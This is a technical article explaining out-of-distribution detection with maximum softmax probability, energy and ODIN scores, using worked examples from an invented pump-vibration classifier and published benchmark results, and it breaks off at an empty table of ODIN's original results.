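# Out-of-distribution detection with maximum softmax probability, energy and ODIN scores, and its limits when data shift over time

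## What the scores are meant to detect

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a deployed machine-learning model does not come from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Developers train and test most models as if every future input will come from that distribution, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe as a closed-world assumption in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Detection is needed because deployed models also receive other inputs, and a classifier still assigns each of these to one of its known classes.

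Research under the name "out-of-distribution detection" began with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a warning score. ODIN followed in 2017 and the energy score in 2020. Each score is a single number computed from an existing classifier.

### A classifier and its outputs

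In an invented example, an electric motor drives a pump, and an accelerometer on the motor's housing takes 10,000 vibration readings a second. Software cuts the readings into one-second windows, and the classifier receives each window as one input, a list of 10,000 numbers. It assigns each window to one of three classes: normal, worn bearing or imbalance.

Internally it first produces three raw numbers called logits, one per class. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

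p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

Suppose the classifier's logits for a window are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. The softmax outputs are therefore 0.936 for normal, 0.047 for worn bearing and 0.017 for imbalance, so the classifier reports "normal".

The denominator sums over only the three known classes. Their probabilities therefore add up to one for any accelerometer reading, and the classifier picks the largest because it has no "none of these" option. Unfamiliar inputs don't reliably produce an even split either, because the exponential turns a lead of 3 in the logits into a twentyfold lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

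### What can change

A window is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). In their setup, test inputs come from a mixture of the training distribution P and another distribution Q, and the detector must decide whether each input came from P.

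This distinction is not sharp, since P and Q may overlap. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and wrote their own. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD only if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has almost none. Photographs of cars meet that condition for a classifier of animals, but readings from a motor that runs slightly rougher than last year probably do not.

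Most of the literature divides shifts by whether the inputs belong to new classes. In a semantic shift, they belong to a class absent from training. For example, the motor's mounting might work loose, a fault that none of the three labels describes. In a covariate shift, the classes are known but their measurements have changed, as when a technician fits a less sensitive accelerometer and a healthy motor produces smaller numbers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes, so an input can be far out on either or both. Both shifts would occur if the mounting worked loose in the same week that the new sensor was fitted.

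A classifier should abstain after a semantic shift, because every available label is wrong, but after a covariate shift a right label still exists and it would usually be better for the classifier to find it. Yang and colleagues report that most work aims to detect semantic shift, and they call the detection of covariate shift controversial outside cautious applications such as medical imaging, where a model should refuse anything unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues go further and count covariate-shifted images as ID, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of detectors on time-series data, lists both kinds of shift as OOD. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the testers wanted flagged.

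A temporal shift is a change in the distribution of the data over time. It may bring new classes, a new appearance for old ones, or both. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the set of labels stays fixed and only the appearance of the classes changes. Research on data streams calls temporal shift concept drift and sorts it by pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden drift, which happens at a precise moment, from gradual drift, and both from recurrent drift, in which an earlier state returns.

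"Gradual" is a loose term, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) pointed out. The old and new kinds of data may alternate, with the new kind becoming more frequent, or the data may pass through intermediate states. Specialists call the second case incremental, and mechanical wear is mostly of this kind. The loose sense, which covers both cases, is usually enough for judging a detector.

| Event at the pump | Kind of shift | Pace | Is one of the three labels still right? |
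|---|---|---|---|
| The mounting works loose (a new fault) | Semantic | Often sudden | No |
| A technician replaces the sensor | Covariate | Sudden | Yes |
| The shaft coupling slowly wears | Covariate at first | Gradual | Yes, until the wear is itself a fault |
| Lubricant thickens each winter and thins each summer | Covariate | Recurring | Yes |

The worn coupling is the hardest row to classify. At some point the maintenance crew would call it a fault in its own right, and the shift would then be semantic, but no single reading shows when that happens. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object more generally, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, that what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is highly subjective.

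If a forklift bumps the pump, one window looks strange and the next looks normal again. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count such one-off deviations as drift, but a detector that scores each window separately should still flag the strange one.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a prediction will be wrong depends on the particular classifier. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and notes that another network with a different architecture or weights will probably have a different scope.

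The scores are meant to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. This depends only on the input and the training data, not on whether the classifier labels the input correctly.

One question is whether the stream of inputs as a whole has changed. To answer it, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use a statistical test to compare a sample of recent data with a sample of the original data. They state that this procedure cannot decide whether a given input is OOD. They add that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts are harmless. A narrower question is therefore whether the stream has changed for the worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) formalises this as a test of whether the model's expected loss has risen too far above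 its starting level.

At the pump, wrong predictions, OOD windows and changes in the stream need not occur together. A window from a bearing in its first days of wear may be labeled "normal" even though the training data include many windows like it. The prediction is then wrong, but the window is ID. A window from the replacement sensor may be OOD and still get the right label. Or suppose the training data cover a full year and 5% of them come from hot days. If that share rises to 60% in July, the stream has clearly changed, but it need not contain any windows of an unfamiliar kind.

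In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, using only scene types found in both. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. That is a serious loss, but an ideal OOD detector would have rejected all the shifted images, including the 84.4% that the classifier got right. MSP separated individual images from the two collections weakly, scoring a random original image above a random shifted one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally detected the shift better, and they improved as the batches grew. (Almansour and Tonguz call a batch a "window", which is not the sense used for the pump.) Detection rates for batches and rankings of single images are not directly comparable,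 but the direction makes sense because averaging 64 images can reveal a difference too small to detect in one.

MSP, ODIN and the energy score were designed to detect whether a single input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed MSP for predicting errors, and tested it on both tasks. None of the three scores was designed to detect whether a stream of inputs has changed over time.

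Researchers seriously disagree about whether these scores measure what they were built to measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that logits carry information about which known label fits, and that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane and may label it with confidence if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. A loose mounting could cause the same kind of error at the pump. If it shakes the motor mainly at the speed of rotation, as imbalance also does, the classifier may report "imbalance" with a top probability near one.

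The argument shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. It also shows that no change to the formula can remove them if the classifier has never learned the distinguishing feature. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ID inputs. This tendency was often strong on their tasks, but its strength on a given machine has to be measured on that machine.

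The confusion affects testing as well. Jaeger and colleagues observe that researchers often say their detector catches a classifier's failures, but then test whether it separates one dataset from another. This test rewards the detector for accepting ID inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked on runway detection for aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they recommend separate monitors for inputs unlike the training data, signs of failure in the model itself, and operating conditions outside the specified range. At the pump, the last monitor could be a simple check on speed and load, without machine learning.

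### From a score to a decision, and how to grade it

A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained classifier, without retraining it, to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax output, and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. ODIN is a modified version of MSP. The energy score combines all the logits into one number, and a high value suggests that the input is OOD. Liu, Owens and colleagues, who proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), reverse its sign so that a higher value means the input is more like in-distribution (ID) data. The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest.

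Two metrics are most common in the literature, and both can be computed by hand with just six windows. The ranking below runs from most to least ID-like.

| MSP | Window | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Normal running | ID |
| 0.90 | Imbalance | ID |
| 0.85 | Loose mounting | OOD |
| 0.70 | Loose mounting | OOD |
| 0.62 | Early bearing wear | ID |
| 0.45 | Loose mounting | OOD |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. Three ID and three OOD windows make nine pairs. The ID windows at 0.98 and 0.90 each outrank all three OOD windows, and the one at 0.62 outranks only the last of them. That makes seven pairs out of nine, an AUROC of 78%, where random scores would give 50% on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useless as a measure of confidence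 and still rank inputs well. The digit classifier that gave noise an average top probability of 91% had an AUROC of 90% on that noise, because most real digits scored higher.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With three ID windows, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be just below 0.62. Two of the three loose-mounting windows also pass, giving an FPR95 of 67%, mostly because one hard ID window scored so low. AUROC and FPR95 can show very different gaps between the same two detectors. In one of the image tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with the energy score raised the average AUROC from 90.9% to 91.9%, while FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%.

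FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is easy to misread because Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call ID inputs positive. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepted, or a missed detection. A maintenance crew would call an ID window flagged as OOD a false alarm, and the choice of threshold fixes the rate of these at 5% in advance.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reverses this convention and treats OOD inputs as positive. Its metric is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. For the six windows, this puts the threshold just above 0.85, and the detector flags one in three ID windows. The same scores therefore give 33% under this convention and 67% under the other, although both figures have the same name.

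Some works mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, treats OOD inputs as positive but measures the error rate at the threshold that 95% of ID data pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the metric as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID but then connects it with false alarms. It helps to check which group the 95% refers to. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

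Post-hoc scores are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Yang and colleagues point out that the cost of retraining can be prohibitive in production, and a score computed only from the classifier's outputs doesn't change its accuracy on known classes. An engineer could add MSP or the energy score to the pump's classifier with a few lines of code that use its three logits, without first collecting examples of unseen faults. The computation is also fast, and Almansour and Tonguz timed MSP at about a quarter of a millisecond per image on a data-centre graphics processor. ODIN is less practical because, although it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, it needs an extra calculation through the network for every input. Liang and colleagues also tuned its two settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset they tested, and a pump's owner will rarely have such data.

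## Computing the maximum softmax probability and the energy score

Both scores start from the logits z_1, …, z_K that a classifier with K classes produces for one input x:

MSP(x) = max_i exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

E(x) = −log [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The pump window with logits 4, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.936. The exponentials of these logits add up to 58.3, and the energy is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, or −4.07. The negative energy, 4.07, is easier to compare with MSP because both are higher for more ID-like inputs.

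In single precision, exp overflows for logits above about 88, so the usual routine subtracts the largest logit m first and adds it back at the end: log Σ exp(z_i) = m + log Σ exp(z_i − m). Computing the energy also requires the logits. If the classifier's software exports only softmax outputs, the energy can't be recovered, because those outputs always add up to one and the size of the original sum is lost.

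### Where MSP comes from

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on one dataset and used its top softmax probability alone to distinguish test examples in that dataset from inputs from elsewhere. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset. Their classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reached 85% against notMNIST, a set of characters in printed typefaces.

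They also tested text and speech. Even in these early tests, MSP could be weak when new data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on Wall Street Journal articles separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The tagger's average top probability on the weblog words was 93%.

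A top probability is badly calibrated when it is a poor guide to how often the classifier is right. It can still rank inputs well, as it did for the noise fed to the digit classifier, because detection depends on the gap between an input's score and the scores of known data. In the 2016 tests, the CIFAR-10 classifier and a similar one for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 both gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 77%. The AUROC was 97% for the CIFAR-10 classifier but 88% for the CIFAR-100 one, presumably because a classifier with 100 classes gives its own test images lower top probabilities.

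### Deriving the energy score

The energy score comes from energy-based models, which assign each combination of input and label a number, the energy, that is low for combinations the model treats as likely. Such a model turns energies into label probabilities by

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / exp(−E(x))

where exp(−E(x)) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y)) over all labels. Liu and colleagues observed that this is the softmax function if E(x, y) is set to −z_y, the negative of the logit for label y. The denominator of the softmax is then exp(−E(x)), and taking minus its logarithm gives the energy score. Every softmax classifier therefore computes the energy on the way to its probabilities and then divides it out.

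Why should this number be lower for familiar inputs? Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with correct label y is

L = −log p(y | x) = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_i)

One step of gradient descent on the logits raises the correct label's logit z_y in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and lowers each other logit in proportion to its probability. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data overall because the correct label's logit dominates the sum in the energy score.

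For the pump window, if "normal" is the correct label, a training step of size 1 changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to about (4.06, 0.95, −0.02), and the energy falls from −4.07 to −4.12. If the correct label is "worn bearing", the same step gives (3.06, 1.95, −0.02), and the energy rises to −3.38. Training thus lowers the energy of inputs that the classifier already gets right and can raise it for those it gets wrong. Since a good classifier gets most of its training data right, the energy falls on balance. But real training changes weights that all inputs share, and nothing in the loss raises the energy of inputs outside the training set, so whether their energy stays higher is an empirical question.

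### How the two scores are related

Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

log MSP(x) = z_max − log Σ exp(z_i) = z_max + E(x)

so MSP is the energy plus the largest logit, z_max. Liu and colleagues regard this as the weakness of MSP. ID inputs tend to have a large z_max and a low energy, and adding the two cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

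Three invented pump windows show what each score responds to.

| Window | Logits (normal, worn bearing, imbalance) | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8.00 |
| B | 5, −1, −2 | 0.997 | 5.00 |
| C | 8, 7.5, 1 | 0.622 | 8.47 |

Each logit of window B is 3 lower than in window A. The differences between logits are the same, so both windows have the same softmax outputs and the same MSP. Their energies differ, and B looks less familiar by that score. Window C has two high logits that nearly tie. It is the most suspicious of the three by MSP but the least suspicious by energy, because the second high logit adds to the sum of exponentials. If only one window could be flagged, a detector based on MSP would flag C and one based on energy would flag B.

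Which score is better depends on what the windows represent. MSP raises a false alarm if C is early bearing wear, which lies between two known classes, while energy misses C if it is a new fault with features of both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes this difference as one of sign: for a given largest logit, the other logits raise the energy-based score and lower MSP. In its tests, MSP did better than energy on one image network, a ResNet-50d, and worse on another, MobileNetV3.

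In single precision, MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, so all such inputs get the same score. Summing the probabilities of the other classes directly, instead of subtracting MSP from 1, preserves the ranking of these inputs.

### Does energy track the density of the data?

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The density p(x) is high where training data are common and low where they are rare, so a score that followed it would be easy to interpret. An energy function defines a density p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal one, so −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) restate this reasoning in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noting that Z can be dropped without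 changing the ranking because it is the same for every input.

The energy defines a density over inputs, but this need not be the density of the training data. Adding a number c(x), which can differ between inputs, to all the logits changes the energy by −c(x) but leaves the softmax outputs and the cross-entropy loss unchanged. A classifier can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with almost any energy function, and more data or longer training cannot remove this freedom.

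*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a case where both versions can be written out. The input is a single measurement x, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed around 2 and −2 with variance 1. One perfect classifier has logits −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. Another has 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. The second pair is the first plus x²/2, so both give the same class probabilities everywhere. At x = 2, the centre of a class, the negative energies are about 0 and 2. At x = 10, far from all the data, they are about −32 and 18. The first classifier's energy correctly marks x = 10 as unusual, while the second's rates it as more typical than the centre of a class. The second energy does not define a density over all x, because the integral of exp(−E(x)) is infinite. It is also the more worrying case in practice, because the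 last layer of an ordinary network computes logits that are linear in its features.

A year before the energy score was proposed, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes log p(x). They used this freedom to add a second training objective that fits the density. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* dropped that objective as too hard to optimise, which also removed the reason to expect the energy score to match the density. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, describes the standard training of these joint models as unstable and in need of frequent restarts.

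Ordinary training limits the constant somewhat, though for a reason unrelated to density. Cross-entropy pushes some logits up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down, which is why the logits in the worked step above added up to 5 both before and after. With a linear last layer and plain stochastic gradient descent, the average of the class weights therefore stays where it started, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it toward zero. The mean logit ends up near zero for most inputs. Windows A and B would then rarely come from the same network, and the negative energy mainly measures how far the largest logit is above the average one, which may well be useful but is not a density.

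Later work has replied by changing the classifier or the score so that the density claim holds:

- Morteza and Li, the second of whom also worked on the energy score, fit one Gaussian per class to the network's internal features and compute the energy from distances to the class centres. If the features really are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the result matches the ideal density-based detector. On CIFAR-100 it cut the average FPR95 from 73.6% to 57.0%, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than plain energy, at 37.2% against 33.0%.
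- Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, train the network with features and class vectors of length one. If each class then follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution (roughly, a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere) and the classes are equally common, the log of the softmax denominator equals the log density of the features up to scale and a constant. They state that ordinary energy need not reflect the likelihood.
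- *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds a class of artificial noise to the training data. For the best possible classifier, the logit of a real class minus the logit of the noise class equals that class's log density plus a constant. Any shift c(x) cancels in the subtraction.

The first repair works on an existing classifier but needs training data to fit the Gaussians. The other two require retraining, so they do not make the density claim hold for a classifier that is already deployed.

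The failure of the claim matters less than one might think, because density itself can be a bad detector. Grathwohl and colleagues measured this with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the unfamiliar data. The density from Glow, a network built to model densities, had an AUROC of 5%, which means it almost always ranked the house numbers as more familiar. Their own network, trained both to classify and to model density, scored 67% with its density and 89% with its MSP. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's energy reached 91%. The evidence for using energy comes from such measurements, and the derivation adds little to it.

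*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) reports that shifted logits can give some inputs extreme scores, because the energy has no upper or lower limit, and that this hurts detection on graph data. Rare classes are a more likely problem at the pump. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) shows that a logit includes the log of how common its class was in training. If 95% of the training windows are "normal" and 2.5% are "worn bearing", this term makes a typical bearing logit about 3.6 lower than a typical normal one, other things being equal. Real bearing faults would then have higher energies and be wrongly flagged as OOD more often. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for such offsets by subtracting each logit's average on ID data before computing the energy.

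### The 2020 comparison

Liu and colleagues trained one WideResNet network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, and tested the scores against six other sets of images. The third score, ODIN, modifies the input before computing MSP at a high temperature.

| Average over six OOD datasets | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 51.04% | 35.71% | 33.01% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 90.90% | 91.09% | 91.88% |
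| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 80.41% | 74.64% | 73.60% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 75.53% | 77.43% | 79.56% |

The energy score has the best average in every row, but the CIFAR-100 detector still accepted almost three quarters of unknown images when set to accept 95% of known ones.

Results on individual datasets sometimes differ from the averages. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on two of the six datasets, photographs of textures (85.2% against 88.5%) and SVHN (91.0% against 91.9%). Energy still had the lower FPR95 on both, so which score is better there depends on the threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, energy had the higher AUROC on all six, but on SVHN it accepted slightly more OOD images than MSP at the 95% threshold (85.8% against 84.6%). Zhang and colleagues later excluded one of the six datasets, LSUN-Resize, from their benchmark because its images contain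 obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature T, which turns the energy into

E(x; T) = −T log Σ exp(z_i / T)

On CIFAR-10 the FPR95 rose as T went from 1 to 1,000, and they recommend T = 1, which leaves the user nothing to tune. Expanding the formula for large T helps explain why:

−E(x; T) ≈ T log K + (mean of the logits) + (variance of the logits) / (2T)

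The first term is the same for every input, and the third vanishes as T grows, so the score reduces to the mean logit plus a constant. But cross-entropy steps do not change the mean. Where the mean barely varies between inputs, the variance term can still affect the ranking, and it treats an unusually low logit like an unusually high one. At T = 1 the exponential makes the largest logits dominate, and training has raised those logits for familiar inputs. Burapacheep and Li similarly found that their own score worked best at roughly the temperature used in training, which is 1 for an ordinary classifier.

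### Standing on current image benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, separates near-OOD from far-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show other objects, such as bottles or apples, and far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenes. For the two versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with up to 1,000 classes, the benchmark divides the OOD datasets by how hard they are to detect. The table gives AUROC in percent.

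| Known data | MSP, near / far | ODIN, near / far | Energy, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 82.9 / 88.0 | 87.6 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 82.5 / 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.8 / 89.5 | 75.9 / 89.5 |

Energy beats MSP on far-OOD images in all four rows, by half a point to four points. On near-OOD images, MSP is slightly ahead in three of the four rows, and ODIN is last in all four. Energy's clear lead over MSP in 2020 has shrunk to an advantage on far-OOD images, the easier cases. The CIFAR-100 ranking seems stable, since *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reran many post-hoc scores on that dataset and got an order that generally agrees with OpenOOD's.

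The ImageNet-1K row comes from a single network, a ResNet-50. Other networks can reverse the order, so the better score in a published table may be worse on an engineer's own network. Hassan (2026), in *DAVIS*, averaged the FPR95 over five OOD datasets for three networks trained on ImageNet. Energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on DenseNet-121 (53.0% against 64.6%) and MobileNet-v2 (61.6% against 71.3%), but a much higher one on EfficientNet-b0 (80.5% against 67.1%).

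Newer methods can be even more sensitive to the choice of network. ASH, which alters a network's internal activations before scoring, had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50, an AUROC of 95.7%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ran the OpenOOD test with a different architecture, Swin-T, where ASH's AUROC averaged 45.4%, below chance. MSP is seldom the best detector, but it did not fail this badly on any of these networks. With Swin-T, it averaged an AUROC of 82.5% and an FPR95 of 57.9%. The method the paper proposes did best in that comparison, with an FPR95 of 39.2%.

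*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) is a harder test that draws its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set and applies 21 post-hoc detectors to eight classifiers. No combination of detector and classifier had an FPR95 below 64.4%. Energy had a better (lower) FPR95 than MSP on seven of the eight classifiers, but a worse (lower) AUROC on five. In the same work, cleaning eleven popular OOD datasets alone reduced the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so part of the error in older results came from the test images rather than the detectors.

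Some of the remaining error may come from using only the logits. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to every layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The best hidden layer reached an AUROC of 96.0% on far-OOD images and 90.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 91.2% and 87.6% for the logits. However, they chose that layer using the OOD test data, and the best layer changed with the kind of shift. When they combined the energies of all layers without using that data, detection was worse than with the logits alone.

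## Computing the ODIN score

ODIN changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a large temperature before the softmax, and it first moves the input a small distance in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. Liang and colleagues found that both changes widen the gap between the scores of ID and OOD images. The calculation needs a temperature T, a step size ε and a threshold δ:

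1. Run the classifier on the input x, divide its logits by T and apply the softmax. Call the largest output S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the input. For a pump window this is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per reading, each giving the rate at which log S changes as that reading increases.
3. Add ε to every reading with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every reading with a negative one: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
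4. Run the classifier on x̃, divide the new logits by T and take the largest softmax output. This is the ODIN score.
5. Flag x as OOD if the score is δ or lower.

ODIN uses the altered input x̃ only to compute the score, and still takes the predicted label from x. Step 3 reverses a well-known attack on classifiers, in which tiny changes to an input lower the probability of the correct label. ODIN doesn't need the correct label because it raises the probability of the class the classifier already predicts.

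Besides the forward pass that classifies the input, ODIN needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass if the software computes only the input's gradient, and about twice as much if it also computes gradients for the weights, which ODIN does not need. Scoring a window therefore takes about three or four times the computation of classifying it, plus memory for the network's intermediate values. Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, used ODIN to detect unfamiliar data on small connected devices and considered the overhead manageable because models on such devices are often small. Software can be a bigger obstacle, since programs built only to run trained networks often cannot compute gradients.

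### What the temperature does

Liang and colleagues expand the softmax as a Taylor series. For K classes and a large T,

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / [K − (K − 1) · U1/T + (K − 1) · U2/(2T²)]

where U1 is the average gap between the top logit and each of the others, and U2 is the average squared gap. The U2 term shrinks faster as T grows, so at a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on U1.

The table shows ODIN scores, computed without the perturbation, for the three pump windows from the previous section. It also includes window D, a new invented example of a bearing fault that looks somewhat like imbalance and nothing like normal running.

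| Window | Logits (normal, worn bearing, imbalance) | MSP | Average gap U1 | S at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 6.50 | 0.33478 |
| B | 5, −1, −2 | 0.997 | 6.50 | 0.33478 |
| C | 8, 7.5, 1 | 0.622 | 3.75 | 0.33417 |
| D | −6, 6, 4 | 0.881 | 7.00 | 0.33489 |

Window C is the most suspicious at both temperatures, but A and D swap ranks. MSP depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, which is only 2 in window D. At T = 1000 every gap counts equally, so window D's gap of 12 to "normal" more than offsets the small one.

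Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of a high temperature in a way that fits window D. They found that ID images tend to have a larger U1 than OOD images, and also a larger U2 when U1 is the same. In their example photograph of a dog, the "dog" logit was close to the "cat" logit but far above those for "car" and "truck". Since U2 lowers the score, a high temperature removes a penalty that falls mainly on ID images. On CIFAR-10 the benefit levelled off at a temperature of about 100.

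At T = 1000, all scores lie just above 1/K. An example by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, uses a threshold of 0.1009 for a ten-class classifier of handwritten digits. Distinguishing such close scores requires enough numerical precision. In the 16-bit arithmetic common on small devices, neighbouring numbers near 0.33 are 0.00024 apart, so the scores of windows A and C would differ by only two or three steps. If the perturbation is not used, computing U1 directly from the logits avoids this problem and gives practically the same ranking.

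U1 also equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the top logit and the mean of all the logits. At a high temperature, the ODIN score still depends on this difference but the energy score does not, which explains why Liu and colleagues found that a high temperature worsens detection with the energy score.

Like MSP, ODIN cannot detect a constant added to all the logits, so windows A and B get the same score at any temperature. The perturbation does not change this, because the constant cancels in the softmax before ODIN computes the gradient. Even a constant that varies from input to input leaves the perturbation and the final score unchanged.

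### What the perturbation does

For a small ε, the first-order expansion of the log score is

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Each reading moves by ε in the direction of its own gradient component, so it adds ε times that component's absolute value to the log score.

The two expansions can be combined. At a high temperature, and apart from a fixed scale and constant, ODIN ranks inputs by

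U1(x) + ε · ‖∇U1(x)‖₁

Suppose two windows both have an average gap of 6.5, but the gradient of that gap has an L1 norm of 500 for one and 200 for the other. With ε = 0.002, the gaps become 7.5 and 6.9, and a threshold between these values separates the windows, which would not be possible with temperature scaling alone.

This helps only if the ID window has the larger gradient norm. Liang and colleagues observed that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of their OOD images, even when the softmax scores were the same. They observed this for certain networks and images, and the expansion does not guarantee it. If a classifier's logits change steeply around windows from a loose mounting, the perturbation will make that fault look more familiar.

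The temperature also affects the gradient. At T = 1, the gradient of log MSP is a sum of the gradients of the gaps, each weighted by the rival class's probability. For window A these weights add up to 0.0034, so a very confident prediction has almost no gradient. At T = 1000 each class has a weight of about one third, however confident the classifier is.

Liang and colleagues saw detection get worse when the step size ε was too large, probably because the higher-order terms that the expansion omits start to matter.

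### The original results

The main tests used a DenseNet, a type of neural network for images, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They also used photographs from the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, either cropped or shrunk to the size of the CIFAR images.

| Known data | OOD data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
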